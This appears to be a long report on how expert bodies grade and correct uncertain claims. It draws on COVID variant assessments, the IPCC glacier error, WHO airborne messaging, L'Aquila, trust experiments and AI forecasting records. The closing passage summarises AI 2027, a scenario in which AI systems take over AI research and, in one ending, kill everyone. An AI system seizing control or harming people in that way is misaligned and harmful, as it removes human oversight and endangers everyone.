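From 2021 the UK's health agencies published short risk assessments of each important variant. Officials rated properties such as transmissibility and severity separately, giving each a colour (red, amber or green) and a level of confidence. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) defines low confidence as little or poor evidence, or disagreement among experts. High confidence requires several reliable, verified sources. The opinion of two trusted experts can be enough for moderate confidence, which GRADE would not allow.

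The format let officials publish what they knew without waiting for the rest. In May 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation* reported moderate confidence that the Delta variant spread at least as easily as Alpha, and "insufficient information" for severity. By 3 June, Public Health England's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) reported high confidence that vaccines worked less well against Delta, but only low confidence that it put more people in hospital.

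The UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England, rated Omicron three times in six weeks.

| Property | 3 December 2021 | 22 December 2021 | 12 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Insufficient data | Green, low confidence | Adults: green, high confidence. Children: amber, low confidence |
| Escape from immunity | Red, low confidence | Red, high confidence | Red, high confidence |
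| Transmissibility | Amber, low confidence | Amber, low confidence | Amber, low confidence |

The second row shows why concern and confidence should have separate ratings. On 3 December, the UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) predicted that Omicron would evade immunity, based mainly on its mutations and experience with earlier variants. Less than three weeks later, real infections had confirmed this. The colour stayed red while the confidence rating rose from low to high, a change that a single scale of concern would have hidden.

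A colour rating can also mislead. On 22 December the UK Health Security Agency rated severity green because people with Omicron were less likely to need hospital care than people with Delta. Officials warned in the text beside the rating that Omicron was spreading so fast that hospitals could still receive very high numbers of patients, but a minister who looked only at the colours would have missed this. In January the agency rated severity in children amber, although the entry beside the rating was "Insufficient data". In December it had used the same words without giving a colour.

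Officials were inconsistent about announcing changes. In July 2021, Public Health England wrote in its Delta assessment that "the changes in this update concern severity and reinfection risk", and explained both. The Omicron assessments have no such sentence, and officials merged, split and dropped properties between issues, so readers had to compare the documents line by line to find what had changed. An AI body that rated models on cyberattacks, biology and autonomy could easily put a similar sentence at the top of each issue.

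### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 or sooner. It called the likelihood of this "very high if the Earth keeps warming at the current rate". The claim was a projection, since it stated a condition, and it was graded. But the IPCC graded the likelihood with "very high", a term from its confidence scale, instead of "very likely", and there was no evidence for either grade.

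The IPCC had cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF for its claim about Himalayan glaciers. Leake and Hastings (2010) spoke to the scientists responsible and reported in *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning* that the claim came from a news story in *New Scientist*. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had repeatedly challenged the IPCC's work on glaciers. A climate scientist explained the error online in December 2009, and on 19 January *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), by the climate scientists at RealClimate, repeated that the claim was wrong and badly referenced.

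The IPCC's leaders responded the next day with a statement expressing regret that one paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and had been drafted without properly applying the IPCC's standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). The statement does not mention the year 2035, *New Scientist* or WWF, and it identifies the paragraph only by its section number, in a footnote. It does not call the claim false or replace it with a better estimate. Most of the first page quotes a different passage, from the summary report, and calls it "robust".

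Readers of the statement alone could not have known what the IPCC had got wrong. Journalists supplied the 2035 date, as Doyle (2010) did in the first sentence of *Himalayan glacier melt overstated*. MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) added that the claim rested on news reports. Critics could also exaggerate what the IPCC had admitted. AFP's *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (2010) reports that Ramesh felt "vindicated" and believed there was no conclusive evidence linking global warming to melting glaciers, which the IPCC had not conceded. The IPCC had tried to prevent this by repeating that glaciers were shrinking, but a plain sentence would have worked better: "We were wrong to write that the glaciers could vanish by 2035; they will lose much of their ice but not disappear by then."

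In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. According to Skeptical Science's *Himalayan glaciers*, the council found that the IPCC took more than a month to respond to the glacier error, and even then did not explicitly acknowledge it or issue a retraction. The IPCC had responded more quickly to some other allegations, which turned out to be unfounded.

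The IPCC adopted a protocol for handling errors in 2011. Anyone can report a possible mistake. The scientists responsible for the volume investigate, and the IPCC publishes a correction if they confirm the mistake. The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New research that overturns a finding has to wait for the next report.

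That distinction is useful because readers should trust a body less after an avoidable mistake but not after an honest update. But AI advisers would also need a procedure for updates. Climate scientists can leave new evidence to the next assessment because the old one usually stays roughly right for several years, while a report on frontier AI seldom does.

### WHO and the word "airborne"

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It explained that the virus mainly travelled in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. WHO was more careful in a scientific brief published at about the same time, writing that an analysis of more than 75,000 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission and allowing for exceptions during some hospital procedures. But the lack of reports was weak evidence, because investigators who mostly look for close contacts are likely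 to miss airborne spread.

Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne". Infection-control specialists reserved it for diseases such as measles, which can infect people across a room or after the patient has left, and hospitals had to use special masks and isolation rooms for any disease with that label. Physicists and engineers used it for any virus people could breathe in from the air. Everyone else took "not airborne" to mean that the air was safe beyond a metre or so and that opening a window would not help much.

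WHO changed its wording in small steps:

- In July 2020, days after 239 scientists had backed an open appeal, it wrote that spread through fine particles in crowded, badly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out.
- In April 2021 it revised a web page to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling such particles, including at distances of more than a metre indoors.
- In December 2021 it used the word "airborne" on that page.
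- In April 2024 it published new terminology, agreed with several public health agencies, under which "airborne" covers inhaling infectious particles at any distance.

When WHO changed the web page, it never announced that the March 2020 message had been wrong. The 2024 document was an agreement on terms across disciplines, and WHO presented it as that rather than as a correction. The clearest admission came from Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, who told the journal *Science* as she was leaving in late 2022 that the organisation should have acted much earlier on the evidence it had.

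WHO had fair reasons for caution in March 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and nobody had shown how much infection came from fine particles. Those reasons supported writing "we do not yet know how far it spreads through the air" rather than labelling its claim "FACT" in capital letters.

### How the corrections compare

| First claim | Dated and graded? | Did the correction name the old claim? | Did it give the reason? | Time taken |
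|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that Alpha is deadlier (Johnson) | Dated; called early, but no grade | Johnson did not; NERVTAG cited the earlier official analysis | Yes, new analyses | 34 days |
| "Realistic possibility" that Alpha is deadlier (NERVTAG) | Both | Yes, with a quotation | Yes | 22 days |
| Insufficient data on Omicron's severity (UK Health Security Agency) | Both | No | Yes | 19 days |
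| Glaciers could vanish by 2035 (IPCC) | Both, with an unfounded grade | Only by section number | Partly: it blamed procedure but did not name the source | Nearly three years; over a month after public criticism |
| COVID-19 is not airborne (WHO) | Dated; "FACT" instead of a grade | No | Not on the web page | 13 months to describe inhalation at a distance, 21 to use the word |

The variant assessments had a slight advantage in this comparison, because data on infections arrived every day and glaciers change slowly. It is also much easier to revise "insufficient data" than to withdraw a claim, but that is a reason to grade early statements. NERVTAG could move from "realistic possibility" to "likely" without admitting a mistake, because it had not made one. WHO could not revise "NOT airborne" without contradicting itself, however much evidence arrived. Grades do not help when nobody has checked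 the source, as the IPCC's use of "very high" in its glacier claim shows.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

In the other cases, advisers or officials overstated a danger, understated one or reported it late. At L'Aquila, in central Italy, the public heard that there was no danger six days before an earthquake killed 309 people.

Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila for months, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. A stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. The next day, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department sent members of the national Major Risks Commission to meet in the city. In a tapped telephone call that later became public, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

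The scientists met for about an hour. According to the minutes, which officials completed only after the disaster, the seismologist Enzo Boschi considered a large earthquake like the one in 1703 unlikely in the short term but said that nobody could rule it out. That statement was defensible, but the public heard a more reassuring one from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said that scientists had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were discharging energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

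The idea about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of 4.1, so small shocks cannot release enough energy to prevent a large earthquake. A swarm of them makes one somewhat more likely. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Survivors later testified that their relatives had stayed inside that night because of what the experts had said.

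In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

People still disagree about what the trial punished. In 2010, more than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter that treated the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutors and the first judge rejected this. The judge said the experts had assessed the risk superficially and so helped to reassure people falsely. The appeals judges considered the scientific assessment separately from what the public was told, and held only De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance. Others think the defendants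 were scapegoats for decades of unsafe building.

The first reading does not fit the judge's reasons, although scientists who saw colleagues facing prison naturally feared it. The appeals court's reading fits the facts best, since De Bernardinis spoke before the experts had met. But he said in their name that there was no danger, while they said that a large earthquake was possible, and nobody publicly corrected him in the six days before the earthquake. His reassurance had a date but no grade. The court settled who was criminally liable, but advisers who hear an official misstate their findings still have good reason to correct the record within hours.

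After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government appointed an international commission on earthquake forecasting, chaired by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan. The commission found no reliable method for predicting the time and place of a large earthquake. A swarm of small earthquakes can raise the probability of a large one many times over, but usually leaves it below 1% a day, so neither "danger" nor "no danger" describes the situation. The commission recommended that Civil Protection keep publishing up-to-date probabilities, test its forecasting models against what happens, and decide in advance what it would do at each level of probability.

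It also wanted the public to receive this information regularly in quiet periods. Someone who has seen the weekly figure for years can tell that a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is large, but that one in 1,000 is still small. The UN panel published its AI brief only after an incident, and its readers had no earlier figure for comparison.

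## What experiments show about readers

Researchers can test on a small scale how wording affects readers. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same text and ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording or from chance. An experiment like this can't show how people in Britain would have reacted in December 2020 if the prime minister had said "we don't know yet" instead of "no evidence", but it can compare how readers respond to the two phrases.

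Researchers usually report an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' answers overlap a lot. If a message lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who read it will still give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 36% of the time.

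### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

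The table gives the combined effects from all four experiments, compared with a figure on its own.

| Added to the figure | How uncertain the figure seemed (*d*) | Trust in the figure (*d*) | Trust in its source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Lower trust in the figure can be reasonable, since people who learn that unemployment figures are estimates should rely on them a little less. Lower trust in the advisory body, shown in the last column, is more worrying because readers who distrust it may ignore everything else it publishes. With a range, that loss of trust was too small to distinguish from zero.

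When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a figure, readers thought the figure about equally uncertain, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. An AI advisory body that publishes a probability of 60–85% should therefore say whether that range is wide or narrow by its own standards. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce readers' trust, but only because they overlooked the word and considered the figure as certain as before.

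The BBC let the team repeat the test on its news website on 15 October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article, which reported that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19), but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. The setting was realistic, but these readers already thought highly of the statisticians, the range was narrow, and the test left out the sentence that had lowered trust in the earlier online experiments.

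Forecasts of AI risk are more uncertain than last month's unemployment rate, so it matters whether the result holds for projections. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that 17% of people in their seventies infected with Covid-19 needed hospital care. Some readers also saw the range, 10% to 34%. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. The researchers then showed 2,309 people in the UK either current or projected Covid-19 deaths, and adding a range again made little difference. Sentences that mentioned uncertainty without giving its size could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source.

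Kerr and colleagues use "verbal uncertainty" to mean a statement that uncertainty exists, not a term such as "likely". Their results are a reason to avoid writing only that "considerable uncertainty remains", but they do not show that using "likely" reduces trust.

### Averages and disagreements

Three reviews have combined results from many such experiments. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had individually found no effect. The pooled result was the same when they included only the seven studies without major design flaws.

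Readers' reactions seem to depend on the reason for the uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and found that most of the negative effects came from disagreement among experts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found smaller differences between types of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). Expert disagreement and technical uncertainty, such as measurement error, made readers' attitudes towards the subject slightly less favourable (by 0.12 and 0.15) but did not change credibility.

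The UN panel has to document disagreement among experts, so it may lose some of its readers' trust, which a statistics office reporting a margin of error does not. The loss looks small, though, and readers would probably react worse if they first heard about the disagreement from a dissenting member.

Opposite reactions can also average out to zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older American research on environmental risks, in which giving a range made the government seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%. An official who has met a few people from that minority could easily conclude that the public reacts badly to ranges.

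Prior beliefs may explain part of the split, but the evidence conflicts. When van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures, people for and against immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that beliefs do matter. They had expected readers to lose trust when a message cast doubt on evidence that supported their existing beliefs. The two teams sorted readers differently. Van der Bles and colleagues compared people by their general attitude to immigration, which could miss the effect because an opponent of immigration may find a particular migration figure either welcome or unwelcome. If the second team is right, people who already fear AI will lose the most trust when a warning about it includes caveats.

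### Labels for weak evidence

Readers react more strongly to a rating of the evidence, such as British intelligence analysts' confidence levels, than to a numerical range. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports experiments with nearly 6,500 people. Those who saw a label saying the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and relied on it less in their decisions. A label saying the quality was uncertain had about the same effect. A label saying the quality was high made no significant difference compared with no label.

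Readers therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless they are told otherwise. A report on AI risk that rates the evidence for only some of its findings would lead them to overrate the evidence for the rest, including any findings its writers left unrated because they knew too little.

Giving a reason for the low rating did not change its effect. This makes one-page summaries easier to write, but it also suggests that readers react to the word "low" and pay little attention to what is wrong with the evidence. They might react the same way to a 70% forecast marked "low confidence". These experiments did not test forecasts, but an advisory body could easily do so before adopting a two-part label.

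Stating uncertainty can also make people less willing to act on a finding. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. They were less willing to wear glasses if the text mentioned a margin of error or rated the certainty of the evidence, whether in plain language or in GRADE's terms. Mentioning the margin of error made people trust the information significantly less only in Norway, and only when the text also included the plain-language rating.

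The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports, more worryingly, that vaccine messages stressing uncertainty lowered trust in the CDC and people's intentions to get vaccinated. These declines are harmful if the messages exaggerated the doubt, because the agency has then misled its readers. If the doubt is real, readers have learned something, though an adviser who wants to persuade people will count the declines as a failure in either case.

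### "Likely" with and without a number

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues ran the largest test of the IPCC's likelihood terms, with 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors had in mind. According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reanalyses the data, participants' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

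Readers tend to interpret probability phrases as less extreme than intended, which makes strong findings sound weaker and remote dangers sound more likely. If an AI body wrote that a catastrophe was "very unlikely", meaning at most 10%, many readers would think the probability was higher. If it wrote "very likely", they would be less sure of the finding than the body was. These errors affect different findings, so they don't cancel out, and they could lead a government to spend money on the wrong risk.

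*Verbal probabilities* notes that people also interpret probability terms differently depending on how severe the outcome is, so the same term can suggest one number for an infection and another for a death. If an advisory body uses "unlikely" for both a chatbot giving bad advice and a severe loss of control, it cannot assume that readers will think of the same probability both times.

Printing the numerical range beside each term helps readers understand the intended probability. In Budescu and colleagues' study, it brought readers' estimates closer to what the IPCC meant. *Verbal probabilities* found the same for the terms used by American intelligence analysts, and a range in brackets within the sentence worked much better than a table that readers had to open separately. These findings support EFSA's rule of printing the range every time. However, readers who understand a forecast may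 still find it unconvincing.

Numbers can also sound too precise. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle that an estimate's precision should match how predictable the outcome is. A speaker who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible, but a range such as 60–80% avoids this. "A 23% chance of losing control of AI by 2040" would sound odd for the same reason, even to people who generally prefer numbers.

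### When the estimate changes

The effects described so far are all responses to a single message. Advisers also want people to believe them after they revise a projection, and the best-known American and British results on this question seem to conflict.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on Covid-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust. As Kerr and colleagues describe the study, people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

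Who raised the doubts also mattered. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that support for using the models fell by 13% after people read a quotation from New York's Democratic governor playing down the forecasts. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it. By the same logic, an AI company's attack on an advisory body might do less harm than a mild complaint from one of the body's own members.

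Three other teams ran two-stage experiments with fictional Covid-19 vaccines and measured trust again after bad news. The papers are *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns) and *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues).

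| Experiment | First message | Later news | Effect of having admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteux and colleagues, 328 people | The vaccine is 60% effective, or between 50% and 70% | It is nearer 40% | Smaller loss of trust in the official and of willingness to be vaccinated (*d* = 0.34 for both) |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues, 2,165 people | An estimate of effectiveness or safety, with or without a range | A result at the bad end of the range | More willingness to be vaccinated after news about effectiveness; similar but not quite significant for safety |
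| Dries and colleagues, 800 people | No link to heart inflammation, with or without a mention of uncertainty | There is a link | Smaller loss of trust in the health authority |

In the first two experiments, Batteux and colleagues also found that admitting uncertainty made almost no difference to trust in the official until the bad news came. But the two announcements differed in their wording as well as in the range. In the confident version, the official promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while in the other, the official said it would "hopefully" do so. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a reaction to the broken promise.

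Stedtnitz and colleagues varied only whether people saw a range and, for one group, added an explanation of it, so their comparison is cleaner. They also found weaker protection. After the update, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine and more likely to call the news "as expected", but they mostly did not rate the vaccine as safer or more effective than the others did. The new result always fell just inside the range, which is the easiest case for the adviser. Batteux and colleagues found protection even though the updated figure of 40% lay outside the range people had been given, perhaps because the official had also said there were things "we don't know yet".

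The experiment by Dries and colleagues most closely resembles the Alpha announcement, because the authority in it first denied a link and then had to admit one. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to reduce trust. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries called the set-up "very artificial" and said she could not conclude from it that more openness would have prevented the loss of trust during the pandemic. The participants were mostly young and educated.

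Timing explains part of the conflict with the American results. A study that measures trust straight after one message can detect an initial loss of trust from giving a range, but not the later benefit. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Kerr and colleagues also measured trust after a single message about projected deaths and found hardly any loss. Two differences remain. Kreps and Kriner's result concerns trust in scientists generally, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the number and the people who produced it. The pandemic was also a fiercely partisan subject in the United States. Asking both questions in both countries would show which difference matters.

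A rough calculation can help advisory bodies decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose that giving a range lowers trust by 0.03 if the estimate holds, as in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, and prevents a loss of 0.34 if later evidence contradicts the estimate, as in Batteux and colleagues'. Giving the range then preserves more trust on average if the chance of a contradiction is above about 8%. For a sentence that only mentions uncertainty, which lowers trust by 0.21, the threshold is about 38%. The figures come from different experiments, so they are only a guide, but findings about frontier AI surely change often enough to pass the lower threshold.

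An official's inconsistent statements can also weaken readers' response to other people's projections. In April 2020, researchers showed 1,900 Americans the latest CDC projection of coronavirus deaths. Participants who had first been reminded that President Trump had earlier played down the threat revised their own estimates less and trusted the government less. The reminders included his reassuring statements, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the inconsistency from the effect of hearing that the virus was harmless. Still, the result gives advisers another reason to correct officials who misstate the advisers' findings.

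### After an "unlikely" event

When an event happens that a forecaster called unlikely, the public may think the forecast was wrong. Batteux and colleagues summarise research on this from three fields. When people learned that a terrorist attack had happened, they found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. Investors trusted financial forecasters less if the forecasters had been wrong without acknowledging uncertainty, but they did not withdraw their money. In a study of geological forecasts, certain and uncertain forecasters lost about the same amount of credibility after an unlikely event.

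The geological result is the exception, perhaps because people read "unlikely" as "won't happen". If the event then happens, the forecast looks wrong to them, whatever caveats came with it. A number such as "one in five" might help, since it makes clear that the event can happen.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a companion to EFSA's rules on uncertainty, describes an experiment that compared forecasts given as single figures with forecasts given as ranges. People found the two about equally credible at first, but found the ranges more credible when judging the forecasts in hindsight. An AI body that tests its wording only at publication would miss this advantage.

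### Labels for unreviewed work

"Preprint" is a poor warning because many people don't know what it means. Some participants in *Public understanding of preprints* thought a preprint was a news story that nobody had proofread or approved yet, or an article "before the paper hits the newsstand". People who believe this may expect small corrections to the wording and not realize that other scientists haven't checked the method.

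The word "preprint" may even reassure readers. *Preprints in times of COVID19*, an opinion article, argues that it implies the paper will eventually be printed and is therefore good enough to publish. The article suggests "unrefereed manuscript" or "manuscript awaiting peer review" instead. The second term could also mislead readers, because it implies that peer review is coming, and some authors never submit their preprints to a journal.

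*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five studies in Germany and the United States. When readers saw only the label "preprint", they found preprints as credible as peer-reviewed articles. When a short text explained what peer review is and that preprints have not been through it, they found preprints less credible.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on quality labels, where adding a reason made no difference. But readers already understand "low quality", while they need to be told what "preprint" or the UN panel's "advance unedited version" means before they can take it as a warning.

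### Officials as readers

The experiments on trust and revised estimates used statements about unemployment, migration and disease, not AI. Their participants were members of the public, whereas advisory bodies write mainly for officials. Officials may be better at reading ranges, and they can contact the authors with questions. But they also have to defend a decision, so they may favor whichever end of a range supports it. The researchers also didn't test whether people could tell a scenario from a forecast. The conjunction experiments come closest, but they measured how likely a story seemed, not whether readers took it for a prediction.

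Participants in these studies usually read one short text from an organisation they had no history with. Dries and colleagues criticise this in their meta-analysis, noting that most studies used fictitious communicators. A body such as the UN panel has critics and a record, and people will judge each new brief partly by the previous one. Dries and colleagues also found that some control groups read a statement of certainty, while others read a statement that didn't mention uncertainty.

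Most readers will also never see the original text. A study of more than two million social media posts about scientific findings found that people shared the more uncertain posts less often. Stating uncertainty may therefore not reduce trust among those who read a sentence, but still reduce how many people it reaches. Experiments that show the text to every participant cannot detect this effect.

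AI advisory bodies could run their own tests, but they would need a lot of officials to take part. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 270 people, split between two versions of a text. Detecting the 0.15 reduction in trust in the figure that comes from giving a range takes about 1,400. A ministry with only 40 suitable readers could still show them a draft and ask each one what probability they think it gives and whether it contains a prediction. If ten of them mistake a scenario for a forecast, that is reason enough to rewrite it, even without a control group.

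## How AI forecasts have fared and how forecasters announced revisions

Even a clearly worded forecast can mislead officials if it is a poor one. Only a few AI predictions with specific dates and numbers are old enough to check, but they show some of the ways forecasters go wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that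 occurred.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

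Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four questions had been independent, these results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models raised all four results, so the experts' advantage is much smaller than this.

Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

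Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. An advisory body should therefore collect its members' estimates separately and publish the median alongside the trend projection. If the two differ, the members should explain why they expect the trend to change.

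People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term catastrophe. An advisory body therefore can't cite its members' short-term record as a reason to trust their estimate for 2100. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm this by then, and superforecasters gave 1%.

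### Asking the same people again

The tournament collected its forecasts in a single summer, whereas the institute's later project, LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its fourth round covered AI's effect on AI research, which some experts think could set off an explosion in capabilities (the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

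The Forecasting Research Institute published its eighth round in June 2026, covering AGI, AI's effect on society and the growth of METR's time horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says this was the first round to repeat a question from the opening round a year earlier. Repeating a question shows whether opinion has changed if the wording and the respondents stay the same. If the respondents change, the institute should also report the result for those who answered both times.

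In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that manages many superforecasters, objected to a blog post summarizing the fifth round, which was about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The company said that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the post lacked nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its complaint resembles those about the UN panel's press release and the Covid Inquiry's summary.

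### Two test scores and the evidence cut-off

LEAP's monthly rounds are frequent by the standards of advisory bodies, but published AI figures can go out of date in little more than a month. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

| Test | Best score at launch | Later best score | Average rise |
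|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 6.6 points a month |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 3.0 points a month |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the FrontierMath score on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models. The first Remote Labor Index score comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and the second from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

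At the average pace, a FrontierMath score would be 13 points too low after the two months between the 2026 Safety Report's cut-off and its publication, and 79 points too low after a year. Scores can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index while two other leading models scored about 21%, so one release could nearly double the best score.

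A report should therefore give the date, the model's name and the version of the test with each score, rather than rely on a single cut-off date in the introduction. The claim "AI agents complete 2.5% of freelance projects" soon becomes false unless it is written as "in October 2025, the best agent tested completed 2.5%".

A committee could also set two cut-off dates, an early one for arguments, which reviewers need months to check, and a later one for numbers in tables, which an editor can replace in a day. The committee would have to agree beforehand which conclusions depend on which numbers. If a chapter argues that freelancers have little to fear because agents fail at 97.5% of projects, someone has to rewrite it when the agents' success rate rises from 2.5% to 41.3%.

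### What kind of document AI 2027 was

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In one of its two endings, the systems kill everyone by mid-2030.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario in *AI 2027* their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but also that it depicted only one of many possible futures. On their website, they describe it as "a research-backed AI scenario forecast", although "scenario" and "forecast" make different claims. Scott Alexander suggested on his blog that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*), which means there is roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast. Most people would not call that a best guess.

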